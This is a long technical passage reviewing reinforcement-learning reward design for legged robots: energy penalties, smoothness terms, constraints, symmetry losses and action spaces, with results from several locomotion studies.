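Designers can also avoid the standing trap by introducing the penalty gradually. Figures from Kordos and colleagues show why this helps. Their final weight is 0.008 per watt, and their trot has an average cost of transport of 0.28. For a robot of about 15 kilograms moving at 1 m/s, that is roughly 41 watts, or a penalty of 0.33. Without an energy term, their policies learn a bounding gait with a cost of transport of 1.18, or about 174 watts, which would incur a penalty of 1.39. Perfect tracking of speed and turning is worth 1.5 in total, so the net reward is 1.17 for trotting and 0.11 for bounding, compared with 0.52 for standing still. With the penalty at full weight, a robot that had learned to bound would therefore get more reward by stopping.

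Kordos and colleagues increased the weight of the energy penalty linearly from zero over the first 12,000 training iterations, so the robot could learn to move while the penalty was still small. They also tested a range of final weights. Higher final weights steadily reduced both the cost of transport and the difficulty of the terrain the robot could cross, but the robot learned to walk at every weight they tried.

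Schumacher and colleagues adjust the weight on muscle effort according to how well training is going, rather than on a fixed schedule. The weight rises while the average return stays above a threshold and falls when the return drops below it. Each time performance recovers, the steps in which the weight changes become smaller. They adapted the weight because a value strong enough to give efficient walking later in training made performance collapse when they applied it from the start.

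Schumacher and colleagues' simulated humans then began bending the knee backward against its limit, so that the joint's mechanical stop kept the leg straight while the muscles relaxed. The researchers responded with a "pain" penalty on torque at the joint limits and on ground forces above 1.2 times body weight.

Schumacher and colleagues' results suggest that saving energy is not enough to produce human-like walking. In their simplest model, a two-dimensional one with 18 muscles, the learned policy's average cubed muscle activity was about a third of that of an older reflex-based controller (0.013 against 0.041). Both gaits stayed within the normal range of human data for about the same share of the stride (67 percent for the learned policy and 68 for the reflex controller), but the team considered the reflex controller's gait more natural. The learned policy was more robust, covering an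 average of 10.4 meters of uneven ground against 2.5. For models with 90 and 80 muscles, the match with human data fell to 50 and 43 percent, even though these figures come from the most human-like policy across ten training runs. Replacing the effort term with cost of transport moved the gait further from the human data. The team also used human recordings to choose the weights of the other terms, so motion data influenced the reward even though the policy never trained on it.

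### Smoothing the control signal

Saving energy smooths movement to some extent. Fu and colleagues tracked several common penalties that weren't in their reward, including those on changes in torque, foot slip and joint speed, and all of them fell during training as energy use fell. Designers usually penalize jerky commands directly as well. The standard *action-rate penalty* charges for the change between successive actions, and *ECO* adds a second term for changes in that change:

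first difference: |a_t − a_{t−1}|²

second difference: |a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2}|²

If a joint target alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 radians, the squared first difference is 0.04 per step and the squared second difference is 0.16. If the target instead rises steadily by 0.1 radians per step, the values are 0.01 and zero. The second difference is therefore better at singling out jitter, while the first also penalizes fast, deliberate movement. A penalty on joint acceleration works like the second difference but applies to the joints' actual motion.

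As reward terms, these penalties also pick up noise from the training process. The learning algorithm varies the actions at random in order to explore. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.25, where Escontrela and colleagues start theirs, a policy with a perfectly constant output still incurs an average action-rate cost of 0.125 per joint. A smoothness term in the training loss avoids this, because it can use the policy's average action. Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS) adds two such terms:

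λ_T × |π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})| + λ_S × |π(s) − π(s̃)|

Here π(s) is the average action in state s, s̃ is a slightly altered copy of s, and the two λs are weights. The first term keeps successive actions close together. The second keeps the action nearly the same when the state changes slightly, so sensor noise produces less motor noise.

*Lipschitz-constrained policies* extend the second idea. A function is Lipschitz with constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Designers encourage such a bound, without guaranteeing it, by adding a loss on how steeply the policy's action probabilities change with the state. If the bound holds with K = 5, an error of 0.01 radians in a joint reading can shift the target by at most 0.05 radians, or 3 newton-meters of torque at a gain of 60. But if a stumble changes the reading by 0.1 radians, the target can move by at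 most 0.5 radians, even if the robot needs a larger correction to stay upright.

An *output filter* leaves the policy alone and smooths its commands afterward. A simple one mixes each new action with the previous filtered command:

y_t = (1 − β) × y_{t−1} + β × a_t

The formula determines the trade-off between jitter and responsiveness. The table shows the effect on jitter and lag for a policy that acts 50 times a second. Jitter here means a target that reverses at every step, and lag is the delay in following a steadily moving target.

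| β | Jitter that remains | Lag | Time to complete 90% of a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 67% | 5 ms | 40 ms |
| 0.5 | 33% | 20 ms | 80 ms |
| 0.2 | 11% | 80 ms | 220 ms |

How much a 20-millisecond lag harms a policy can depend heavily on the gait. Kordos and colleagues added this delay to two simulated policies that had trained without it. The trotting policy's velocity error rose from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s. For the bounding policy, which spends about a quarter of its time with no foot on the ground, the error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s, and in one example the robot tipped over after about five seconds. A filter present during training should do less harm than this because the policy can learn to act earlier.

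### A hand-written reward with 13 style terms

In practice, designers combine many penalties. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained the quadruped ANYmal in under 20 minutes to cross rough ground. Their well-known combination has nine terms, two for following the commanded velocity and seven others. The 13-term baseline that Escontrela and colleagues used is a longer version. The table lists the baseline's style terms and the behavior each one discourages.

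| Style term | Weight | Behavior it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical trunk speed | −2 | Bouncing along |
| Trunk roll and pitch rate | −0.05 | Rocking and lurching |
| Trunk tilt | −0.01 | Traveling with the nose down or leaning to one side |
| Joint torque | −0.00001 | Straining, as in a deep crouch |
| Joint acceleration | −0.00000025 | Vibrating the legs |
| Change in action | −0.01 | Commands that jump between steps |
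| Collisions of parts other than the feet | −1 | Crawling on the knees or shins |
| Early end of the episode | −0.5 | Gaining speed by falling |
| Joint below its lower limit | −10 | Resting on the joint's mechanical stop |
| Joint above its upper limit | −10 | The same at the other end |
| Torque above the motor's limit | −0.0002 | Relying on strength the motors lack |
| Time each foot spends in the air | +1 | Shuffling or tapping with tiny steps |
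| Large contact forces | −1 | Stamping |

The weights differ so much partly because the quantities have different units, so a term with a small weight can still be important. Escontrela and colleagues print the torque and acceleration terms without squaring them, which would make both negligible at these weights. Rudin and colleagues square them, so the missing squares in the later paper are probably a notation error.

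The combination works well against the worst gaits. At a command of 0.4 m/s, it cut the cost of transport of Escontrela and colleagues' quadruped from 14.03 to 1.54 while the robot still averaged 0.41 m/s, though a style reward learned from dog recordings did better. Subtler faults are harder to remove. Rudin and colleagues report that their policies always trotted but often dragged a leg or held the trunk too high or too low until the team retuned the weights. This may be because none of the reward terms sets a trunk height, and the term for time in the air adds up all the feet, so more air time for three legs can make up for one that drags.

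Rudin and colleagues also had to change the terms for other robots. They reduced the torque penalties for the lighter Unitree A1 and added a reward for standing on one foot to get the two-legged Cassie to walk.

### Limits instead of penalties

A penalty's weight sets an exchange rate between unlike things, such as watts and accuracy, and there is no obvious way to choose it. *Constrained reinforcement learning* lets the designer state a limit instead. Training maximizes the return J subject to an average cost C staying at or below a threshold b. The usual method maximizes

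J − λ × (C − b)

and after each round raises λ if the cost is over the limit and lowers it if the cost is under, but never below zero. For a fixed λ this is an ordinary penalty. The gain is that training finds the weight, while the designer supplies a number with a physical meaning.

*ECO* compares a fixed energy penalty with an energy limit on BRUCE, a humanoid 70 centimeters tall. It tests nine penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. The low weights barely reduced energy use, the high ones made the robot fall, and none balanced efficiency and stability well. It then tests limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules per 24-second episode and selects 60, an average of 2.5 watts, as the best compromise. On the real robot, walking at about 0.12 m/s, the policy with that limit drew 1.7 watts on average, compared with 3.9 for the policy with a fixed penalty. It also walked with straighter knees, lighter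 steps and less bobbing, none of which had been specified.

The limit may not account for all of the advantage. Because λ starts at zero, the robot learns its first steps before energy use is penalized much, as it does with the gradual schedules above. The study doesn't test a fixed penalty phased in over time, so it can't show how much of the advantage comes from the timing.

Kordos and colleagues use *constraints as terminations*, a method from earlier work by Chane-Sane and colleagues, to apply limits at each time step. Breaking a limit on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, change in action or trunk tilt gives the episode a probability δ of ending, and δ grows with the size of the violation up to 0.25. Training applies this probability by multiplying the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ, without actually stopping the episode. A robot that earns a reward of 1 per step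 with a discount factor of 0.99 has a return of 100. If it breaks a limit at every step with δ = 0.25, its return drops to about 2.9, and no realistic gain in speed can make up for that loss. The method relies on the reward being positive, because ending an episode early would raise the return if future rewards were negative.

The table shows how Kordos and colleagues' simulated Unitree Go2 performed under different set-ups. The last column gives the highest share of time steps over a limit, across all limits and joints.

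| Training set-up | Cost of transport | Steps over a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward in the style of Rudin and colleagues | 0.64 | 13.3% |
| Limits as terminations, no energy penalty | 1.18 | 0.9% |
| Energy penalty, no limits | 1.53 | 53.4% |
| Energy penalty, limits as penalties | 0.34 | 1.9% |
| Energy penalty, limits as terminations | 0.28 | 0.5% |

In the third row, the policy trained with an energy penalty but no limits exploited errors in the simulator and used more energy than the policy with no energy penalty. Fu and colleagues did not have this problem, perhaps because they kept the joint targets within a narrow range. Turning the limits into penalties worked much better than leaving them out, but only one of the three penalty weights that Kordos and colleagues tried produced a stable trot. That policy still exceeded the torque limit about 15 times as often as the one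 trained with terminations.

Constraints worked better for hardware limits than for gait style. When Kordos and colleagues added constraints on each foot's air time and the number of feet on the ground, the robot kept bounding, its cost of transport rose from 0.28 to 0.43, and it managed only easier terrain. They tried three air-time thresholds, and none restored the efficient trot. The motor determines the torque limit, but a good air time depends on the robot, the speed and the ground, so a fixed value can rule out the best gait.

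Calling these limits "hard" also overstates what they do, because they shape training and nothing in the finished policy stops the real robot from exceeding them. Adding more limits can make training more difficult. When *ECO* added limits on self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot clearance, the robot fell sooner, and no method tested met the self-collision limit. But with the energy limit alone, BRUCE walked unnaturally, and *ECO* kept a second limit on how far the policy's actions could depart from left-right symmetry.

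## Symmetry constraints

The limit on asymmetric actions in *ECO* is one of several ways to discourage a lopsided gait, which training often produces even when a robot's left and right sides are identical. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning fast and agile quadrupedal locomotion over complex terrain*, trained a controller for the Unitree A1 quadruped and found it less stable on the left. The robot fell after slipping to the left at high speed. With a controller trained from a different random seed, the robot withstood a steady pull to the left but fell when the researchers pulled it to the right.

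Chang and colleagues attribute asymmetry to unbalanced training data. A policy generates its own data, so a small early preference for one side can give it more practice on that side. Mittal, Rudin and colleagues observe in *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024) that further training tends to magnify an asymmetry once it appears.

### Symmetric policies and symmetric gaits

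A *symmetric policy* responds to a mirrored state with the mirrored action:

π(M_s(s)) = M_a(π(s))

Here M_s mirrors a state and M_a mirrors an action. Mirroring swaps the left and right joints and reverses the sign of sideways quantities. A command to drift left becomes a command to drift right, while forward speed stays the same. The designer has to write this mapping for every sensor and motor, and a wrong sign on one joint would train the wrong movement.

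If the body and the task are both symmetric, mirrored actions in mirrored states lead to mirrored results and equal rewards. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) infer in *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* that the optimal policy must be symmetric. Strictly, this holds only where a single action is best. A robot standing with its feet together may do equally well by stepping off with either foot, and either choice breaks the symmetry.

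In a *symmetric gait*, the right side of the body repeats what the left side did half a stride earlier. A symmetric policy, which responds to mirrored states with mirrored actions, doesn't guarantee such a gait. A robot following one can still limp, always keeping its left foot in front. The same policy can also produce the mirrored limp, and the starting pose or a stumble determines which one appears. Abdolhosseini, Ling and colleagues (2019) warn of this outcome in *On Learning Symmetric Locomotion* and suggest that keeping one foot in front may even help with balance and agility.

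The definition also permits the left and right sides to move in unison. Mishra, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting learning using symmetry in a biologically-inspired domain*, note that a symmetric policy can produce either this gait or a walk, in which the legs alternate.

### The mirror-symmetry loss

Yu and colleagues introduced the mirror-symmetry loss for locomotion in 2018. They added it to the loss of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small, cautious steps:

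total loss = L_PPO + w × Σ |π(s_i) − M_a(π(M_s(s_i)))|²

The sum covers the 20,000 simulated steps in each training round, π(s) is the policy's average action, and the weight w is 4. Suppose the policy applies a torque of 30 newton-meters at the left knee and 10 at the right in some state. In the mirrored state, it should apply 10 at the left and 30 at the right. If it applies 14 and 30 instead, the right knee's torque is off by 4 after mirroring back, which adds 4² = 16 to the sum.

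Besides the delay in any reward for symmetric movement, Yu and colleagues give a mathematical reason for keeping this term out of the reward. If R is the return of an episode, p is the episode's probability under the policy, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights, then

∇E[R] = E[R × ∇log p] + E[∇R]

Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO estimate how the network's weights affect expected reward by changing which episodes occur. They leave out any direct effect of the weights on the reward for a given episode, which is normally zero. A symmetry term compares two outputs of the network, so it depends directly on the weights. Adding it to the reward would make the direct effect nonzero, but the algorithm would still leave it out. Ordinary differentiation accounts for this effect if the symmetry term is in the training loss instead.

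Yu and colleagues tested the loss on four simulated bodies: a simplified biped, a full humanoid, a quadruped and a six-legged creature. They combined it with a strong penalty on torque. Without assistance, the policies typically fell slowly or stood still, so the researchers attached a virtual spring and damper to the pelvis, which prevented sideways falls and pushed the body toward its target speed. They gradually reduced this assistance to zero during training.

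The form of the help affected what the character learned. In one variant, the researchers put the character between two walls that gradually moved apart. The character learned to lean on a wall to reduce its penalty for falling, leaned further as the gap grew, and eventually fell over.

The table gives the results for the two-legged bodies. The Symmetry Index here compares the average torque in the two legs, and lower is better.

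| Task | Training set-up | Average torque magnitude | Symmetry Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biped walk | Assistance and mirror loss | 2.01 | 0.0153 |
| Biped walk | Assistance only | 2.98 | 0.1126 |
| Biped walk | Neither, with a weak torque penalty | 5.96 | 0.0416 |
| Biped run | Assistance and mirror loss | 5.57 | 0.0026 |
| Biped run | Assistance only | 6.05 | 0.4982 |
| Humanoid walk | Assistance and mirror loss | 6.20 | 0.0082 |
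| Humanoid walk | Assistance only | 7.84 | 0.0685 |
| Humanoid run | Assistance and mirror loss | 17.10 | 0.0144 |
| Humanoid run | Assistance only | 18.56 | 0.0391 |

The loss had its largest effect on the running biped. Without it, the index was 0.4982, which means that one leg's average torque was about 1.7 times the other's. With it, the difference almost disappeared. The loss also reduced torque in all four tasks.

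The third row shows that the index is a poor measure of gait quality. That walker was jerky and used twice as much torque as the walker in the second row, yet its index is much better (0.0416 against 0.1126). Abdolhosseini and colleagues add that a total for each leg can't distinguish a large torque at the right hip from a large torque at the left knee, and that it discards the torque's direction.

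The table also has no row for the mirror loss alone, because policies trained that way failed to walk. Abdolhosseini and colleagues conclude from the learning curves that, without the assistance, the loss did not significantly improve on plain PPO and made learning worse for the humanoid.

### Other ways to impose symmetry

Bohlinger and Peters replaced some recorded training steps with their mirror images. A designer can also keep every step and add a mirrored copy with the same reward.

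PPO assumes that the current policy generated its data, but that policy did not sample the mirrored actions. The algorithm weights each sample by the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. If the old policy was lopsided, its probability of the mirrored action can be tiny, and dividing by it makes training unstable. Mittal and colleagues instead divide by the old policy's probability of the original action, which that policy sampled.

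Suppose that, for one joint, exploration has a standard deviation of 0.25 radians and the mirrored action lies 1 radian from the policy's average action in the mirrored state. If an update moves that average 0.05 radians toward the mirrored action, the uncorrected ratio rises from 1 to 2.2, far outside the range of about 0.8 to 1.2 that PPO typically allows. With the correction, the ratio is below 0.001 if the original action was the policy's average, so the sample has almost no influence. This keeps training stable, but it also suggests that mirrored data can't easily repair a policy that is already very lopsided. Consistent with this, Mittal and colleagues found that the method worked best when the network started with small weights, which make its early actions small and therefore nearly symmetric.

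Algorithms that learn from stored experience don't need data from the current policy. Mishra and colleagues added mirrored data to one such algorithm, and a simulated quadruped learned faster when data was scarce. A body can also have more than one symmetry. In *Phase-Based Multi-Gait Learning for a Salamander-Like Robot*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) mirror their data left to right, front to back, and both ways at once, so each recorded step yields four training steps, including the original.

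**Symmetric networks.** A network can be symmetric by construction, and researchers call such a policy *equivariant*. Abdolhosseini and colleagues use one inner network f for both sides of the body:

left action = f(s, M_s(s))

right action = f(M_s(s), s)

Mirroring the state swaps the two inputs, so the left and right actions also swap, whatever the network's weights are. For a central joint, such as one that bends the torso forward, the network adds its outputs for the state and its mirror image, so the command is the same for both. For a sideways bend, which must reverse under mirroring, the network subtracts one output from the other. Input scaling can break this symmetry. Designers usually rescale each sensor reading by its observed average and spread, so if the left knee has moved more than the right, the two knees get different scales. Computing the scales from the data and its mirror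 image together gives both knees the same scale.

Phase-based mirroring uses a clock to divide the stride into two halves. The robot uses π(s) in the first half and M_a(π(M_s(s))) in the second, so the policy learns only half a stride and the robot repeats it in mirror image. The designer must fix the stride's duration in advance, and the commands can jump when the robot switches halves.

Chang and colleagues instead switch according to the robot's stronger side. They find that side by hitting the simulated robot from different directions, then use a mirrored copy of the network to cover the weaker side.

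### Head-to-head comparisons

Abdolhosseini and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. To avoid the flaws of the torque index, they plotted a joint's angle against its velocity over a stride for each leg. They then shifted one leg's curve in time to match the other's as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference, so lower values in the table are better.

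| Method | 2D walker | 3D walker | Stepping stones | Cassie robot, imitating a reference motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.06 | 2.16 | Failed | 0.49 |
| Mirrored data | 0.39 | 1.61 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mirror loss | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Phase-based mirroring | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Symmetric network | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Every method improved on training without a symmetry constraint, and the mirror loss and phase-based mirroring were the most consistent. Only the symmetric network makes the policy exactly symmetric, but on the 3D walker and the stepping stones its gaits were less symmetric than those from the mirror loss, which enforces symmetry only approximately. An exactly symmetric policy would produce this result if it settled into one of two mirror-image gaits, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

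The apparent effect on symmetry also depends on the measure used. On Cassie, the mirror loss worsened the torque index from 9.3 to 15.7 percent but reduced the difference between the two legs' curves from 0.49 to 0.31.

Abdolhosseini and colleagues found that symmetry had no consistent effect on learning speed. On the 3D walker, the unconstrained policy eventually earned a higher return than any of the symmetric ones. On the stepping stones, the unconstrained policy made no progress in any of its five runs and often stopped before taking a step. They recommend symmetry for better-looking motion, but not necessarily for faster training.

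In that study, mirrored data was the least effective method overall. Mittal and colleagues found the opposite when they compared their corrected version with the mirror loss on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and getting the quadruped ANYmal to climb a box. Mirrored data gave the highest return and the fastest learning. The mirror loss made the policy more symmetric but slowed learning, and increasing its weight slowed learning further.

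Their explanation is that the mirror loss ignores reward. If the policy finds a better action on its left side, the loss penalizes the mismatch with the right side regardless of which action is better. Mirrored data includes the reward, so training favors the better action on both sides.

The two studies also measure different things. Mittal and colleagues measure symmetry between tasks, such as climbing a box in front of the robot and climbing one behind it. Without a constraint, ANYmal usually learned to climb in only one direction, always with the same leg first. When the box was behind it, it turned around, climbed up and turned around again. When trained with mirrored data, it climbed backward directly. The gap in return between equivalent goals fell from 1.02 to 0.12, while the average return rose from 15.5 to 17.5. The study doesn't measure gait symmetry, so it's still unclear whether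 the corrected method would beat the mirror loss on ordinary walking.

Nie and colleagues compared an equivariant policy with the mirror loss on a simulated G1 humanoid. The last column of the table shows the equivariant policy trained with an ordinary value network, which estimates future reward. In the other equivariant version, the value network must also give mirrored states the same value.

| Measure | No constraint | Mirror loss | Equivariant | Equivariant policy, ordinary value network |
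|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity error (cm/s) | 16.4 | 13.9 | 9.9 | 11.1 |
| Difference between legs half a stride apart (rad) | 0.225 | 0.166 | 0.079 | 0.092 |
| Departure from a symmetric policy (rad) | 0.308 | 0.082 | 0 | 0 |

The unconstrained robot took steps averaging 13 centimeters with one foot and 25 with the other. With the mirror loss, the steps were more even, but the robot still tended to veer left. The equivariant policy had the lowest velocity error, with a standard deviation of 1.5 cm/s against 8.5 cm/s or more for the others. Its legs still differed slightly, even though the policy was exactly symmetric.

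All of these policies also received a clock signal, a pair of sine and cosine values that set the rhythm of the gait. Mirroring reverses the sign of both values, which moves the clock forward half a cycle. The symmetry constraint therefore links each state to its mirror image half a stride later, much as phase-based mirroring does. If only one gait fits the clock, that gait has to be symmetric. The equivariant network's lead over the other policies is due to the network itself, since they all had the same clock, but its steps might be less even without one.

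Researchers still commonly use the mirror loss to train humanoid controllers, often without testing how much it contributes. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with Perceptive Internal Model* (Long, Ren et al., 2024) applies it to both the policy and the value network of a controller that climbs 15-centimeter stairs, but doesn't report results without it.

### Hopping, uneven loads and imperfect robots

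A two-legged hop fully satisfies a symmetry constraint. If a robot stands in a pose that is its own mirror image, a symmetric policy must give both legs the same command. The next pose is symmetric too, so the robot can never put one foot ahead of the other. Abdolhosseini and colleagues point out that a character starting with its legs together and its arms out will probably hop. Mittal and colleagues note that a quadruped likewise can't lift its right front foot from a symmetric stance without also lifting the left one.

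Small random changes to the starting pose usually solve this, and a clock signal avoids it by making the two halves of the stride different. Neither rules out hopping. Abdolhosseini and colleagues still saw it occasionally, and Yu and colleagues' humanoid hopped when they made its legs much stronger.

Hopping is dangerous on small footholds, where a landing on both feet leaves little room for error. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo in the Steps*, trained a G1 to cross gaps, narrow beams and stakes, and found that the mirror loss alone could lead to synchronized hopping. They added an *alternation loss*:

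L_alt = average of max(0, cos(a_left, a_right))², counted only when the robot moves faster than a set speed

The cosine compares the lists of commands for the two legs. When the commands point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the loss is at its maximum of 1. A cosine of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25, and unrelated or opposite commands give a loss of 0.

With the alternation loss, the share of time that both feet were on the ground fell from 81 to 31 percent. On a course of boxes, the robot reached the end in 96.7 percent of trials with both losses and 85.0 percent with neither. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from alternation. Synchronized steps appeared even though the reward already included a style term learned from motion data. The alternation loss prevents them by specifying what the legs should do, so it would also penalize a two-footed jump where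 jumping was the best way across.

A robot carrying an uneven load needs an asymmetric gait. Yu and colleagues trained their humanoid to walk with a 10-kilogram object in its right hand, and it moved more vigorously on the left to compensate. They argue that the mirror loss allows this because it constrains actions, not poses, and that requiring symmetric poses would probably waste torque on the loaded side. But the load also makes the constraint slightly wrong. The policy's input contained joint positions, joint velocities, foot contacts and target speed, but nothing about the object. Mirroring the pose therefore left the object in the right hand, so the best action for the mirrored pose may not be the mirrored action. A soft loss can tolerate such errors, but an exactly symmetric network with the same inputs can't. If the input included the weight in each hand, mirroring would swap the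 two values and the constraint would be correct again.

Real robots have a similar problem, since their payloads are uneven and their motors wear at different rates. For this reason, Mittal and colleagues prefer mirrored data to a strictly symmetric network. Their policy climbed boxes in both directions on a real ANYmal. They suggest this may be because training encouraged symmetry but left the policy free to adapt to the robot's asymmetries. But the policy was trained in simulation, so it can't have adapted to wear on that robot, and general robustness seems a more likely reason.

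Strict symmetry may be less of a handicap than it appears. Nie and colleagues' equivariant policy also worked on a real G1, including on grass, sand and stones. The policy receives a short history of sensor readings, from which it could detect that the left knee is responding weakly and compensate. It would still be symmetric as long as it would compensate in the same way for a weak right knee.

Perfect symmetry may not be natural for people either. Abdolhosseini and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether healthy human walking is symmetric, partly because most people have a dominant side.

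## How the choice of action space shapes the gait

Mirror losses and mirrored data don't change the form of the policy's output. In most of the experiments so far, the policy has output a target angle for each joint, but it can also output a torque, a correction to a fixed rhythm or a code for a learned movement. This choice of *action space* affects the gait even when the reward stays the same. Early in training, the policy acts almost at random, and depending on the action space, the robot may collapse, shake on the spot or already take steps. Training then reinforces whichever movements earn some reward. Some action spaces also make certain movements impossible, whatever the reward.

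### How a PD controller filters vibration

A PD controller follows slow changes in its target closely and fast ones only partly. *HumanX* (2026), a method for teaching humanoids skills from videos of people, sets the gains of each joint as follows:

k_p = I × ω²

k_d = 2 × I × ζ × ω

Here I is the motor's inertia as it acts on the joint, and ω is the natural frequency, at which the joint would swing on its spring without damping. The damping ratio ζ determines how the joint settles. If ζ is above 1, the joint doesn't overshoot. *HumanX* uses a natural frequency of 10 Hz and a damping ratio of 2.

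Suppose the target angle swings back and forth f times a second, and write f₀ for the natural frequency in Hz. The joint then swings by this fraction of the target's movement:

1 / √( (1 − (f/f₀)²)² + (2ζf/f₀)² )

The table gives the result for the *HumanX* setting and for a joint with a quarter of the stiffness, which halves the natural frequency.

| Frequency of the target | Joint movement, f₀ = 10 Hz | Joint movement, f₀ = 5 Hz |
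|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 94% | 80% |
| 2 Hz | 80% | 55% |
| 5 Hz | 47% | 25% |
| 10 Hz | 25% | 12% |
| 25 Hz | 9% | 3% |

A walking leg swings once or twice a second, so the joint follows most of that movement but filters out most of a 25 Hz vibration. A softer joint filters out more of the vibration but also follows the walk less closely. The control rate sets a firm upper limit on the vibration frequency a policy can command, because one back-and-forth swing takes at least two decisions. The limit is 25 Hz for a policy that acts 50 times a second and 5 Hz for one that acts 10 times a second.

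Below that limit, a policy can compensate for the filter by making its targets swing more widely. To vibrate the stiffer joint by 0.05 radians at 25 Hz, it has to swing the target by 0.56 radians. The softer joint requires a swing of 1.56 radians. The policy can do this only if its output range is wide enough and the motor is strong enough. The calculation leaves out ground contact and the mass of the leg, which would suppress the fastest vibration further.

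Both *HumanX* and *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) tie the size of the policy's outputs to the motor. An output of 1 shifts the target by

0.25 × (maximum torque / k_p)

For a motionless joint at its default angle, this shift produces a quarter of the maximum torque, so early random outputs produce moderate forces at both strong and weak joints. The formula doesn't enforce the torque limit by itself, since an output of 5 would call for 125 percent of the maximum.

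### Torques and target angles compared

A policy that outputs torques has no spring or damper between it and the joint, so a random torque keeps accelerating the joint until another torque or the joint's mechanical stop halts it. Random target angles instead keep pulling the joint back toward its default pose.

Peng and van de Panne (2016), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, tested how much the choice of action space matters by training two-dimensional simulated animals to copy a reference gait. They compared four kinds of output, all at 60 decisions a second. The table gives some of the final scores, where 1 is the highest possible reward.

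| Policy output | Biped walk | Raptor run | Dog bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torques | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Target velocities | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Target angles | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Muscle activations | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Torque control generally did worse on the more complex bodies, and its scores fell fastest when the policy made fewer decisions per second. The torque-driven dog jittered but handled bumpy ground surprisingly well. Peng and van de Panne suspect that the jitter kept its trunk from touching the ground long enough to count as a fall. They judged the muscle-driven motion the most natural, but the reward, which measured similarity to the reference motion, barely reflected this.

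Target angles are now the usual choice for quadrupeds, and the survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) suggests that this result is one reason. But the reward in the experiments behind this result already described the gait in detail. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that, without a reference motion, target angles often sped up early learning but had only a limited advantage over torques. It attributes the difference to the reference motion, which gives the policy good default angles that it only has to adjust.

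In *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran torque policies on a real quadruped, the Unitree A1. Their policy chose torques 200 times a second, while the comparison policies chose target angles 50 times a second for a PD controller running at 200 Hz. When the reward covered only velocity, the torque policy learned more slowly at first but reached a higher return than target-angle policies at three stiffness settings. A higher return on such a reward needn't mean a better gait, as with the vibrating quadruped.

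For the real robot, Chen and colleagues trained the torque policy with added reward terms that kept the hips and thighs near a standing pose, partly to make the gait look natural. The same reward did not work for target angles, so they had to remove those terms and the one for body orientation, and halve the weight on time in the air. A plausible reason is that the target-angle policy outputs offsets from a standing pose, so its action space already favors that pose. Torques have no comparable default, because the torque needed to stand depends on the robot's position and surroundings, so the torque policy's preference for an upright stance came from the reward.

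The torque policy also withstood three downward kicks, while the target-angle policy fell after the second. This was a single demonstration, and Chen and colleagues say that training with such kicks could improve the target-angle policy.

Later work doesn't support a single best action space. *Action Space Design in Reinforcement Learning for Robot Motor Skills* (Eßer, Margolis and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the practical effect of the choice to how the policy behaves at the start of training and what happens between its decisions. The Lamarr Institute's summary of that work, *Action Space Design*, reports that two robots with the same locomotion objective can perform better with opposite action spaces. A good policy from one action space can often be adapted to another with similar results. This suggests that the second action space could already express the behavior, but training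 in it was less likely to find it.

Designers also mix the two. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the policy output joint stiffness along with joint position. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026) adds a torque command to the target angles of the joints that propel the robot. Those joints have a stiffness of only 10 to 15 newton-meters per radian, compared with 100 at the joints that swing the leg sideways or twist it. With target angles alone, the robot can push off only by setting a target some distance from the joint's actual angle.

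### Stiffness on real robots

A policy can compensate for its controller's stiffness, so stiffness alone doesn't determine how softly a robot moves. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, trained one policy to hold a pose firmly through a soft controller and another to yield to pushes through a stiff one. They also found successful policies for several tasks, including walking with a simulated G1, with both soft and stiff gains and both light and heavy damping. They had to retune the action settings for each pair of gains, and they found only one setting that worked for the G1 with soft, lightly damped joints. They measured success at the task, so the results don't show that the gaits were equally natural.

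The gains mattered more when policies moved from simulation to a real robot arm. Stiff, heavily damped settings gave the largest errors, mainly because the arm oscillated rapidly. The formula above predicts less oscillation with more damping, but it takes the target as given, and a policy keeps changing the target in response to sensor readings. Bronars and colleagues think the stiff controller turned small errors into large torques, which pushed the arm into states the policy hadn't seen in simulation.

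These settings had also given the closest match between simulated and real motion when the arm followed a smooth sine wave, so a designer who chose gains by that test would have picked the ones that transferred worst. Across all the gain settings, acting less often reduced the share of trials with jitter from 21.8 percent at 100 decisions per second to 5.0 percent at 10. A walking robot probably can't lower its decision rate as far, because it may not be able to wait a tenth of a second before responding to a stumble.

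Softer joints also helped on the humanoid BRUCE, where *ECO* reports that high ankle gains combined with sensor noise made the robot unstable when its feet touched the ground. But Bohlinger and Peters chose stiff joints because stiffness makes each action's effect more predictable, which helps a robot stay upright early in training. The best gains for fast learning can therefore differ from the best gains for hardware.

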